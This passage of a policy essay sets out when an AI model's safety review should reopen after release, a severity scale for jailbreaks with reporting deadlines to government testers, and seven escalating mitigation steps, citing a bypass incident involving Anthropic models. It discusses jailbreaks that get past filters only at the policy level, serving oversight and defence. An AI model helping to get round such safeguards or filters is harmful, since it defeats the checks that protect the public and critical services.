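Before release, the reviewer and the developer should agree on which events will reopen the review, because afterwards each has a reason to argue about what counts. Most events require repeating only part of the review.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new base model, or substantial further training | The capability tests and the attacks on the safeguards |
| New tools, better scaffolding or much higher usage limits | The capability tests on which the model came closest to succeeding |
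| A looser filter or a narrower policy | The stored attacks, plus some that the developer hasn't seen |
| A different fallback model | Capability tests of the substitute, with its own safeguards on |
| A change to tone or personality | Behaviour tests of the finished product, then a limited release |
| Use that falls outside the recorded test range | New tests for that use |
| A jailbreak rated CJS-2 or higher | An independent attempt to reproduce it and extend it to harder tasks |
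| Stolen weights | The safety case, with the developer's filters counted as absent |
| Serious harm, or a near miss | Whichever check should have prevented it |

A jailbreak below CJS-2 needs only a routine repair, unless it exposes a danger the reviewers had never considered. The size of an update matters less than whether it changes something reviewers relied on. For example, changing one line of the system prompt could undo Anthropic's repair for conversations about suicide. A much faster version of the same model might not change anything reviewers relied on.

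Companies can't be the only ones watching for these events. The safety framework that METR (2025) placed in the public domain includes independent outside evaluators in monitoring after release.

In June, news of the bypass travelled from one company's chief executive to the Treasury Secretary, neither of whom could test it. The first call outside Anthropic should have gone to CAISI. Existing deadlines, such as California's for critical incidents, mostly cover harm that has already happened. Europe's code of practice gives companies two days to make a first report after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach and ten after a death. Jailbreaks need a faster schedule of their own, because a warning is most useful before anybody gets hurt:

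- **CJS-0 and CJS-1:** the developer includes them in a monthly summary to the government testers.
- **CJS-2:** the developer tells the testers within a week.
- **CJS-3:** the developer tells the testers within 24 hours, along with any other developer whose model might have the same weakness.
- **CJS-4:** the developer telephones the testers within an hour of confirming it, then warns the operators of whatever attackers could hit, such as water companies.

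A company should tell customers as soon as a repair changes what its product will do for them. It can usually wait until the repair is working to tell the public, but should then explain what failed.

Developers can take several measures before withdrawing a model, from the least disruptive to the most:

1. Suspend the accounts that are using the technique.
2. Lower the filter's threshold for the affected kind of task, so that it blocks more.
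3. Send that whole category of requests to a weaker model.
4. Switch off the feature that makes the technique dangerous, such as the ability to run programs.
5. Limit the model to customers whom the company has checked.
6. Go back to the last version that passed review.
7. Withdraw the model.

The right starting point depends on the severity score and on whether anyone is using the technique. For the hypothetical attack on water companies, a developer should go straight to the fourth or fifth step within hours and withdraw the model if that fails. For Amazon's finding, the third step would have been more than enough. Fable already sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, so Anthropic could probably have done the same that Friday afternoon with every request to look for software flaws. Security teams would have lost a useful tool for a few weeks, but everyone else would have kept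 the product. If the source who spoke to Axios was right that a fix or a pause would have prevented the controls, sending those requests to a weaker model might also have ended the dispute that day.

The government's choice of law made a moderate response less likely. Lutnick used export controls to restrict who could have the models, although the concern was about one kind of task. A statute on AI releases should let officials order the smaller steps, and any order should state what evidence would lead officials to lift it. None of the seven steps affects copies of open-weight models already downloaded, so for those models a repeat review can only warn people what to defend against.

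Businesses that depend on a model should assume that they could lose access to it in an evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to customers from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends finding every internal tool that calls the model, including through aliases, fallback settings and other suppliers. Customers should also check whether a substitute meets their own rules before switching, and record when they switch. The software firm behind the hospital's help-desk tool could do most of this in a quiet week by running the tool on Opus 4.8 for a day and noting which of the administrator's usual questions it gets wrong.
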